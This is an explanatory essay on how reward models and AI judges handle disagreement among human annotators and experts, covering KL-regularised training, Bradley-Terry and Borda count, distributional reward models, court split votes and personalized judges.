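Suppose the reward model has learned the 0.405 gap correctly. Slocum and colleagues' result, a 98.3% chance of plan A at β = 0.1, then follows from the training objective in a few steps.

Let q be the probability that the policy recommends plan A. The reference policy, which is the policy before this stage, recommends each plan with probability 0.5. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so we can set plan B's reward to 0 and plan A's to 0.405. The expected reward is then 0.405q.

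Training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The policy should therefore maximise:

0.405q − β[q ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.5)]

At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference to the total. The slope of the reward term is 0.405. The slope of the expression in brackets is ln(q/(1 − q)), because the two 0.5s cancel. Setting the total slope to zero gives:

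ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0.405/β

With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.05. The odds of plan A are therefore e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, and q is 0.983.

| Probability of plan A | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.000 | 0.203 |
| 0.60 | 0.243 | 0.002 | 0.241 |
| 0.983 | 0.399 | 0.061 | 0.338 |
| 1.00 | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.336 |

A policy that matches the specialists' 60/40 split gets a much lower total reward than one that recommends plan A nearly every time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the 0.405 describes how judges vote, but the policy's objective counts it as reward, so the policy gets more by choosing plan A more often.

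The policy would reproduce the 60/40 split if the developer set β to 1, or left β at 0.1 and divided the rewards by ten. Either change would also weaken training on every other question, including those with a clearly better answer. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially recommends each plan equally often ends up recommending plan A 60% of the time only when the specialists are split about 51 to 49.

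This limits what a developer gains just by keeping every vote. If training on the majority label gave a reward gap of, say, 2, the policy would recommend plan A virtually every time. Training on all ten votes lowers that to 98.3% of the time. The user would hardly notice the difference, so the developer also has to change the later training.

### What annotators disagreed about

The 0.405 gap also rests on the assumption that a reward model can predict how judges would split on a particular pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, four annotators said whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5.

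Most of these annotators weren't hired as experts in the subject of the question. MultiPref recruited 189 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. It required them to be fluent in English and used their education to judge their expertise. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 US crowdworkers from Scale AI.

Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator thought the first answer was significantly better and at least one thought the second was.

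Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause of disagreement, allowing several causes per pair. Response length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Formatting contributed to 20% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%. In MultiPref, annotators also often disagreed about how a model should refuse a request.

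Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That seems right for necklaces, but it may not carry over to medicine or law, where a longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary warning. Even in these datasets, 14% and 24% of the disagreements involved factual errors or similar faults in an answer that one annotator may have noticed and another missed. Sorting the disagreements into categories also required judgment. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 examples from each dataset, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 and 0.58.

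The reward models' scores distinguished poorly between disputed and agreed pairs. One type of model learned from combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34 points, much closer to the gap for an agreed winner.

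Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry models more cautious both on pairs with an agreed winner and on agreed ties. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the average predicted probability that a judge would prefer the model's favourite fell from 0.79 with majority labels to 0.67 with all votes. For agreed ties, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. When Zhang and colleagues used small reward gaps to pick out sharply disputed pairs, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. One difficulty is that the gap should be near zero both when ten specialists find two answers equally good and when five strongly prefer each answer. This is the main reason to predict a spread of scores instead of a single one.

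Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't make Bradley-Terry models better at predicting individual preferences. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the one trained on all votes. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. Each test used only 500 pairs, so differences this small could be chance. The lack of a visible gain may be why developers who look only at accuracy see no reason to stop using majority labels.

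Language models used as judges had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs, about as often as in pairs with an agreed winner (73.1%). Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive questions from general tests that use such judges. This would stop a test from penalising a model for a defensible choice, such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. But in a test of professional judgment, it would also remove the cases where a client is most likely to want a second opinion.

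### Does comparing answers change the disagreement?

Developers often prefer comparisons to scores because people use scales differently. One examiner's 3 may be another's 4, even if both would rank the essays in the same order. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found little agreement on exact scores but more on which ideas were stronger.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested scoring against pairwise comparison on 150 Chinese paintings of three kinds. For each kind, five experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition, and also compared the paintings in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.795 for comparisons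 and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gain tended to be larger for subjective qualities.

Part of this advantage could come from the amount of data. Each expert gave a painting one score per quality but compared it with about 24 others, so an occasional slip mattered less in the comparisons. A five-point scale also produces many ties. The researchers report that comparisons still did better when they equalised the number of judgments. But this result is about rankings built from many comparisons, and it doesn't show that two experts would agree more often about a single pair.

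Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured agreement on single items and found no such advantage. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, two to a pair. The annotators scored each answer on its own and, at a different time, compared the two answers in each pair. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons, which included how much better the preferred answer was. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the scores into preferences to make the two formats comparable, kappa was 0.38 for the scores and 0.40 for the comparisons.

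The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The painting experts judged named qualities in their own field, while the students judged "quality" under deliberately vague instructions. Nobody has shown that comparisons make doctors or lawyers agree more about a single contested case.

The format affected which items looked contested. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two annotators were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items. The preference implied by an annotator's scores exactly matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, though most of the mismatches involved a tie, not a reversal. A developer who collects only comparisons might therefore treat a case as contested when scores from the same people would have made it look settled.

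Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality, so they can rank fifty paintings without showing whether the best one is any good. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by taking the order from the comparisons and setting the scale with paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. For the specialists' patient, the equivalent would be to ask both which answer is better and whether each one is safe to follow.

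### When the majority is probably right

Majority labels make most sense when there is one right answer and judges make independent mistakes. Suppose two answers calculate a drug dose and only one is correct. If each pharmacist picks the correct one 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of nine 90.1%. Here the developer wants a policy that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time even when the vote was 60/40, because nobody should get the wrong dose 40% of the time. The same argument is the usual reason for discarding annotators who often disagree with their colleagues.

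Even here, the tally is worth keeping, because the majority label is the same whether the vote was unanimous or split. If the two answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand, a three-to-nothing verdict is right 93% of the time, but a two-to-one verdict is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single pharmacist. A developer who can collect 3,000 votes can use three per label to get 1,000 labels that are 78.4% accurate, or one per label to get 3,000 that are 70% accurate. The larger set may be better for training a model.

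Experts who learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes. Suppose each pharmacist on a panel is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of cases, but only 10% of the time on the rest, where the standard teaching is misleading. Each is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of nine would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but here it is right only about 80% of the time, and a larger panel can't do better than 80%.

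A majority can also outvote the one person who found the problem. Suppose one of two financial reports contains a serious formula error that each grader has an independent 30% chance of spotting, and that graders who miss it prefer that report because it looks better. In a panel of three, at least one grader spots the error 66% of the time, but a majority does so only 22% of the time. In the remaining 44% of cases, only one grader spots the error and the faulty report wins. If the graders wrote down their reasons, as they did for GDPval, the developer can check the dissenter's objection before recording a winner.

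## Reward models that predict a spread of judgments

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't distinguish annotators who are indifferent between two answers from annotators who are evenly split. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. They first analyzed how an ordinary reward model handles disagreement.

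They attribute the problem to hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The judge's identity is hidden context if a developer pools votes without recording who cast them. So is a passing mood, or a fact about the patient that the specialists knew but the prompt leaves out.

### How ordinary training adds up votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled votes ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

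The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are two answers, but may not be when there are three. Suppose the specialists also consider plan C, a weaker course of plan B's drugs. The six who favour the operation rank the plans A, B, C, and the four who favour drugs rank them B, C, A.

| Plan | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
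| B: drugs | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: weaker drugs | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Plan B gets the highest score, although six of the ten specialists prefer plan A to either alternative. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.3 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of specialists prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially recommended A and B equally often would end up recommending B about 21 times as often as A.

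In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that the ranking depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons, even with unlimited data. In this example, B overtakes A once plan C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, even though C is nobody's first choice. They found the same effect when they estimated people's preferences from 1,519 questions in public opinion surveys. Changing the mix of options could reorder the ranking on 306 questions and change the top choice on 136.

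Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the six surgeons' allies claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and plan A would win.

Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit the grants, which spares most students a small annoyance but seriously harms the others. No method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are.

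It isn't obvious that the average is the right target for expert judgments. How strongly a specialist prefers plan B doesn't necessarily reflect how much it would benefit the patient.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

In the simpler version of distributional preference learning, the model predicts a mean score μ and a spread σ (a standard deviation) for each answer. It treats a judge's scores for the two answers as independent draws from normal curves, which gives:

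P(a judge prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a distribution with more than one peak.

Votes can reveal an answer's spread through comparisons with other answers. Suppose two answers each have a mean of 0. Judges agree that one is average (spread 1) but disagree about the other (spread 3). Against a poor answer with mean −2 and spread 1, the average answer wins 92% of votes and the divisive one 74%. Against a good answer with mean 2, they win 8% and 26%. A model can fit this pattern only by giving the divisive answer a larger spread.

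Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which half the judgments were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. So the model detected the hidden context, though differences between two sets of judges following different instructions are easier to detect than differences between specialists interpreting the same evidence.

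### The same votes fit many spreads

The formula depends only on the gap in means divided by the combined spread. A gap of 1 with a combined spread of 4 gives Φ(0.25), or about 60%, and so does a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves every predicted vote unchanged. No amount of voting data can therefore determine the scale, which statisticians call an identification problem.

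Judges compare answers to the same prompt, so the formula may also allow a different multiplier for each prompt. If so, a predicted spread of 4 for one patient and 1 for another wouldn't necessarily mean that specialists disagree more about the first patient.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it meets a low threshold and a high one, here called "acceptable" and "excellent" and placed at scores of 0 and 1. For example, half the specialists might rate each of two answers excellent, while 84% rate the first acceptable and only 60% the second.

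If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that match the shares clearing the low and high bars, then:

spread = (high bar − low bar) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low bar + spread × z₁

For the first answer, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and spread are both 1. For the second, z₁ is about 0.25 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is still 1 but the spread is 4. The two answers are equally good on average, but four in ten specialists wouldn't accept the second.

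In the experiments, the extra labels came from an existing reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 model, which scored each answer. Fang and colleagues set the bars so that equal shares of answers fell below the low one and above the high one. A single automatic score per answer can fix a scale, but it contains no information about how specialists disagree. The proof assumes that the votes and the extra labels reflect the same underlying judgments, which is doubtful when people supply the votes and a model supplies the labels.

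The method improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. After training on MultiPref, a small ordinary reward model scored 71.7%, one with an unanchored spread scored 73.2%, and one anchored with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4%. None of the baselines received the extra labels, so some of the gain may come from the DeepSeek model's judgment. On a second test, based on human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

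### What anonymous votes can and can't show

Fixing the scale doesn't show whether the spread comes from specialists disagreeing with each other or from each specialist being inconsistent. Suppose plan A gets 60% of the votes. Each specialist might pick A six times in ten, or 60% of specialists might always pick A while the rest always pick B. If votes are anonymous and can't be linked by specialist, the two cases look identical in the data.

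Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that people fall into types that score the same answer differently. When votes are anonymous, no method that minimises an average loss over the data, as most practical training does, can reliably estimate how much those types differ.

To tell these cases apart, the developer only needs to know which two votes came from the same person. A code number for each specialist would be enough, without names. If every specialist picks A with probability 0.6, the chance that one specialist would pick A twice is 0.6² = 0.36. If 60% of specialists always pick A and the rest never do, the chance is 0.6. Subtracting the square of the overall share (0.36) leaves 0 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. The result measures how much the probability of picking A varies between specialists. The two votes can be on different questions, because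 a model trained on many such pairs can estimate the chance that one specialist would pick A twice on the same question.

This doesn't contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues' results, because their spread includes a judge's wavering along with the differences between judges.

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer with a vote from every type on every pair can train a policy directly toward the average score. With more than three types, however, any loss that reliably reaches that target must discard every pair on which the types disagreed. The unanimous pairs are enough because votes are noisy. In a simplified example with two types, suppose one favours A by odds of 3 to 1 and the other favours B by 9 to 1. They agree on A 7.5% of the time and on B 22.5% of the time, so unanimous votes favour B by 3 to 1, which reflects the second type's stronger preference.

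This calculation treats consistency as a sign of strong preference, which is questionable for professionals. A cardiologist may choose plan B every time and still think it only slightly better.

### Distributions with several peaks

A normal curve has one peak, so it can't show that six specialists scored a plan 8 and four scored it 4. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that can represent such a split. The model reads a prompt and an answer, then assigns each digit from 1 to 9 a probability of being the next token. The developer rescales these probabilities to add up to one and uses them as the predicted distribution of ratings, which requires no new parts in the model.

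The model was trained on about 130,000 comparisons, mostly from public datasets. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer exceeds one drawn independently for the rejected answer. This pushes ratings of the preferred answer toward 9 and ratings of the rejected one toward 1. The researchers also labelled answers good, normal or bad, and used the labels to steer ratings into the ranges 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, respectively.

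They argue that such a distribution can capture disagreement between annotators. It can, but the model may not learn the right distribution from votes. Suppose six specialists score plan A 8 and plan B 4, and four score them the other way round. If the model predicted exactly these distributions, independent draws would score A higher 36% of the time and B higher 16% of the time, and would tie 48% of the time. The training loss gives no credit for ties. It would be much lower if the model scored plan A 5 with certainty, and plan B 4 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, which reproduces the 60/40 vote exactly. Counting a tie as half a win for each plan, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, makes the true distributions fit as well as the false ones, but no better.

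The main tests of the ordinal model measured its accuracy, its calibration and how well it separated good answers from bad. They didn't compare its predicted distributions with repeated human ratings.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model works like the diffusion policies in robotics, but produces scores instead of movements. A language model with fixed parameters condenses the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers. A small second network uses those numbers to turn random noise into a score. Repeating this 32 times with different noise gives 32 scores, which form the predicted distribution.

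Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They added noise to each rating and trained the network to predict the noise. They trained another version on 273,000 pairwise labels. These labels contain no ratings, so the researchers made up ratings that always put the preferred answer one point above the rejected one, and added a Bradley-Terry loss.

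### Do the peaks match real disagreement?

To compare with people, Wang and colleagues used the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2, here on a scale from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of answers, and 24% of answers had both low and high ratings.

One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of points by which predicted ratings would have to move to match the actual ones. For helpfulness, the model's distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer. For correctness, the model was also closer on this measure (0.85 against 1.02), but the baseline did better on the other two, so it is unclear whether looking at the individual answer helped much.

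The remaining errors are large. On helpfulness, the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares added up to 0.907 out of a maximum of 2, so about 45% of the probability was on the wrong rating. Small panels account for some of this. If raters at large split 60/40 between two ratings and a model predicted exactly that split, its prediction would still differ from the shares in a panel of three by an average of 0.46 on the same measure.

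The predicted distributions were more likely to have several separate peaks when people disagreed more about an answer's helpfulness. This happened for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those whose ratings spanned more than one point, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But if 43% of answers have ratings that span more than one point, only about 53% of the answers with several predicted peaks belong to that group, so a developer who used the peaks to find contested answers would do a little better than by picking answers at random.

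### What a predicted spread means

A wide distribution can have at least three causes: individual judges are inconsistent, judges disagree with one another, or the model has too little data to predict their judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their spread to cover the first two but not the third. But every model is trained on limited data, so in practice its spread may include all three.

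More data doesn't always remove a model's ignorance. Raghu and colleagues showed that a model can predict disagreement among doctors who agree perfectly, if the doctors have information that the model lacks. In the paper on the ordinal model, a wide distribution means low confidence and several peaks mean disagreement between annotators. But a model that can't tell whether an answer is excellent or dangerous could also predict two peaks, even if every specialist would give the same verdict.

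Repeated judgments of the same patient, from one specialist and from several, would separate the possible causes of a wide predicted spread. If each specialist is consistent and they all agree with one another, the spread comes from an error in the model.

### Using the spread in training

Developers usually average the distribution back into one score, as Wang and colleagues do for ordinary training. In the example with scores of 8 and 4, plan A averages 6.4 and plan B averages 5.6. If a developer used these averages as rewards at β = 0.1, a policy that started with even odds would favour plan A by about 3,000 to one, even if the reward model had learned the split perfectly.

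Developers can instead lower the score of answers with a wide spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile of the predicted distribution, the score that 99% of the predicted judgments exceed. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The version with evenly spaced scores did so for 32.1% when they used its average and 13.4% when they used the first percentile. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2% with either method, two percentage points below the ordinary model.

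The benefit is less clear elsewhere. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the average before choosing the best of several answers, and gained between 0.06 and 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also got better results with lower percentiles, but the chosen answers were judged by another reward model rather than by people.

Caution makes sense when the low scores come from someone who noticed a danger, but in a contested case it can favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Suppose all ten specialists score "wait a month and come back" at 6. Plan A has the highest mean, 6.4, but its standard deviation is 1.96. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations lowers its score to 5.6, so waiting wins even though every specialist ranks it second. A policy trained this way would learn to avoid whatever experts disagree about, including treatments that most of them would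 choose.

The third option is to pass uncertain cases to a person. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain verdicts, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1% in one test of helpfulness. This implies that the model was right on about 64% of the comparisons they set aside, so passing those to a person would improve accuracy only if the person were right more often than that. The study didn't pass them to a person.

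The uncertainty score is highest when either answer is equally likely to win, which also happens when both are equally good and the choice doesn't matter. If the model only lacks information, a specialist with the patient's full record can resolve the uncertainty. If specialists disagree about the case, the choice depends on who is on duty, and deferring to that specialist helps only if they learn that colleagues would choose differently.

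### How far the methods have faced qualified experts

Most of the evidence comes from people who weren't judging questions in their own profession. Fang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used datasets such as HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Shirali and colleagues used public surveys and simulated preferences for long, short or medium-length text. For the ordinal model, experts picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones, which are the cases where members of a profession are least likely to disagree.

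Raghu and colleagues' retinal study used doctors' own grades, but its model predicted one number for each photograph rather than a distribution of scores for each possible recommendation.

A direct test could have ten specialists score both plans for each patient, say whether each plan is acceptable and whether it is excellent, and repeat the exercise some months later under the same code numbers. Their answers would supply human anchors, and the repeat would distinguish specialists who waver from those who consistently disagree. A panel of ten would also rarely be unanimous when the profession is divided. If the profession splits 60/40, ten randomly chosen specialists would all agree about 0.6% of the time, compared with 28% for three.

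## Split court votes and business-idea ratings: training on vote shares or on each expert

Courts already record some of the data such a test requires. When judges at the European Court of Human Rights disagree, the judgment gives the vote count, for example nine to eight. Most datasets for predicting the court's decisions keep only the result.

### How the judges split

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, added the judges' vote counts to one of these datasets. People who complain to the court allege violations of particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges rule on each article separately. Three judges handle cases under settled law, seven sit in an ordinary Chamber and 17 in the Grand Chamber. The dataset has 11,000 cases and 17,604 pairs of a case and an alleged article. The judges split on about 7% of the pairs, and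 in roughly 60% of the split Chamber votes only one judge dissented.

Xu and colleagues also tested which factors were associated with wider splits, measured by entropy, which is 0.41 for a 6–1 vote and 0.60 for a 5–2 vote. Average entropy was 0.51 when the accused state had a strong democratic reputation and 0.48 when it didn't. This difference is small, about the effect of changing one in six 6–1 votes to 5–2. The gap was larger for applicants regarded as vulnerable (0.62 against 0.50), but the reported t-value of 1.89 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 printed in the paper, so this result could be due to chance.

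### Training on the vote share

Soft-label training uses the vote share as the target instead of the winning side. Say five judges find a violation and two don't. If p is the model's probability of a violation, the loss (cross-entropy) is:

−(5/7) ln p − (2/7) ln(1 − p)

With a single majority label, it is −ln p.

| Model's probability of a violation | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the 5–2 share |
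|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.32 |

When the target is the vote share, the loss is lowest, as with the ten specialists' votes, if the model predicts the actual split, which here is 5/7. A model that gives the majority outcome a 99% probability has a much higher loss because of the two dissenters.

The method barely helped. Xu and colleagues used LegalBERT, a small language model pre-trained on legal text. After training on majority outcomes, its predicted probability of a violation differed from the share of judges who voted for one by an average of 41 percentage points on split votes and 25 points on unanimous ones. A model that always answered 50% would have done better on the split votes, missing by an average of about 27 points if the votes with more than one dissenter divide evenly between 5–2 and 4–3.

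Soft labels reduced the gap on split votes from 41.0 to 40.7 points, a change far smaller than the variation between training runs, but they made the model less likely to give near-certain answers on these cases. The effect on the gap was probably small partly because the training data contained little disagreement. Only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs had split votes, mostly with one dissenter, so switching to shares moved the average target by about 1.5 points. The text may also leave out whatever divided the judges.

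A cruder method, temperature scaling, makes every prediction less confident by dividing its log-odds by a constant, here 5.5, so a 95% probability becomes 63%. This cut the gap on split votes to 28 points but raised it on unanimous votes from 25 to 37. Xu and colleagues rightly don't count this as a better match to the judges, since the method only moved every prediction toward 50%. The test set had only 112 split pairs, and they didn't try larger language models, which might do better.

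### What the share leaves out

A target of 5/7 omits who dissented and why. One dissenter may think the applicant's treatment wasn't severe enough, while the other thinks the article doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that the judge from the accused state dissents more often than other judges when the court finds a violation. A 6–1 vote may therefore reflect a doubtful case or a predictable dissent, and the soft label is 0.857 either way.

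Lawyers can also disagree about which facts matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases, predict the outcome for each alleged article and highlight the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 pairs of case and article, the average kappa between the two experts' highlights was 0.24, and the highest was 0.56. One expert highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373, out of about 2,764. This difference in length explains little of the disagreement, because kappa would have been around 0.85 if the shorter selections had always fallen inside the longer ones.

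Much of the disagreement seems to come from an imprecise question. The experts agreed less on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, because it has many parts and nobody had told them which one the applicant relied on. They also agreed less on secondary allegations that the court's database had omitted. Missing information divided the HealthBench physicians too. Surprisingly, the experts agreed more on cases where the judges had split. The researchers suggest that the law had since become settled. Another possibility is that a close case depends on a few facts that every lawyer recognises as decisive, even if they disagree about what follows from them.

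Models trained to predict the outcomes relied on different words from either expert, with a kappa of only 0.09 to 0.12. A model can therefore predict a ruling without using the facts that lawyers consider important.

### Scoring a model against several lawyers

Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a model has learned a split, because it depends only on the model's most likely answer. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes soft accuracy, which takes the smaller of the predicted and actual shares for each answer and adds them up. If the judges vote 5–2 for a violation and a model predicts 90% to 10%, its soft accuracy is 0.714 + 0.10, or 0.81. A model that predicts 45% to 55% gets 0.45 + 0.286, or 0.74. Under ordinary accuracy, the first model scores 1 and the second scores 0.

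Their main expert dataset contains 11,000 requests for legal help sent to an Australian charity. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers read each request and chose one or more of 33 areas of law, with an agreement of 0.454 (Krippendorff's alpha). Since a problem can belong to several areas, the shares don't add up to one, and the researchers use a related score, soft micro F1:

2 × (sum of overlaps) / (sum of all actual and predicted shares)

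For example, 80% of lawyers choose housing and 40% choose neighbour disputes, while a model predicts 60% for each. The overlaps are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 2 × 1.0 / 2.4, or 0.83.

Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets, mostly about subjects such as hate speech. Two of the simplest methods did best. One trains on soft labels, and the other includes each example once for every annotator, with that annotator's label. Each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of 78 comparisons. But on the lawyers' data, neither clearly improved the larger model's ordinary F1 scores, which compare its answers with the majority's.

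The researchers also collected about 1,200 judgments from 18 lawyers on which of two models' predictions for the same request was more accurate. Soft micro F1 and an older measure of the distance between distributions best matched the lawyers' ranking of the training methods. For the larger model, ordinary F1 was almost unrelated to that ranking. This is good evidence that the soft scores measure something lawyers care about. But a lawyer asked which prediction is more accurate may choose the one closer to their own view rather than to the spread of their colleagues' views. MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), a summary from the university of one of the researchers, adds that the test relied on a single private dataset.

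### Twenty-seven experts and 307 business ideas

Instead of learning vote shares, a model can learn each expert's judgments separately. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* tested this with 27 experts who scored 307 product ideas that language models had generated from patents in three fields. Each expert had at least five years' experience in the relevant field, and all used the same written scale for each of six qualities. They first scored how specific an idea was and skipped the other qualities if it was too vague. In total, they gave 3,109 scores.

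The researchers then had language models predict an expert's score. They gave an "aggregate" judge up to nine example scores from other experts, and a "personalized" judge up to nine from the expert whose score it had to predict. In both cases the examples came from other patents.

The first two columns of figures show the experts' agreement with one another (alpha) in two of the fields. The last two show the overlap between the half of the ideas each judge scored higher and the half the expert scored higher, where 1 means the two halves contain the same ideas.

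| Quality | Experts, language technology | Experts, materials chemistry | Aggregate judge | Personalized judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Need | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

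A negative alpha means less agreement than chance would produce. It can occur even when experts rank ideas identically, if some score more strictly than others. For example, if one expert scores four ideas 1, 2, 1 and 2 and another scores them 3, 4, 3 and 4, alpha is −0.40 when calculated from squared differences between scores. The experts' average scores did vary widely, especially for need and market size. Screening out vague ideas probably lowered agreement too, because the remaining ideas were more alike.

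The personalized judge came closer to the expert on five of the six qualities. In one example, an expert and the personalized judge both gave an idea for customising medical-record software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, the judge on the grounds that the use was already known. The aggregate judge gave it a 4. Part of the advantage must come from learning how strict each expert is. But strictness can't explain all of it, because the table is based on which ideas fall in the upper half of each expert's scores and of the judge's, and adding a point to every score doesn't change that.

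The exception was innovativeness, on which experts agreed relatively well. If colleagues share a standard, their scores are nearly as useful as the expert's own. The researchers compared the aggregate judge with individual experts but didn't test how well it predicted the experts' average, so the result doesn't show that averaging is a mistake. A company that wants a panel's overall view might still prefer the aggregate judge.

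### One network, many experts

Those judges learned about an expert from a few examples in the prompt. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) instead trains a network on each annotator's labels. The network has a shared part, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a separate output for each annotator, which uses those numbers to predict that person's label. Training on a text uses only the annotators who judged it.

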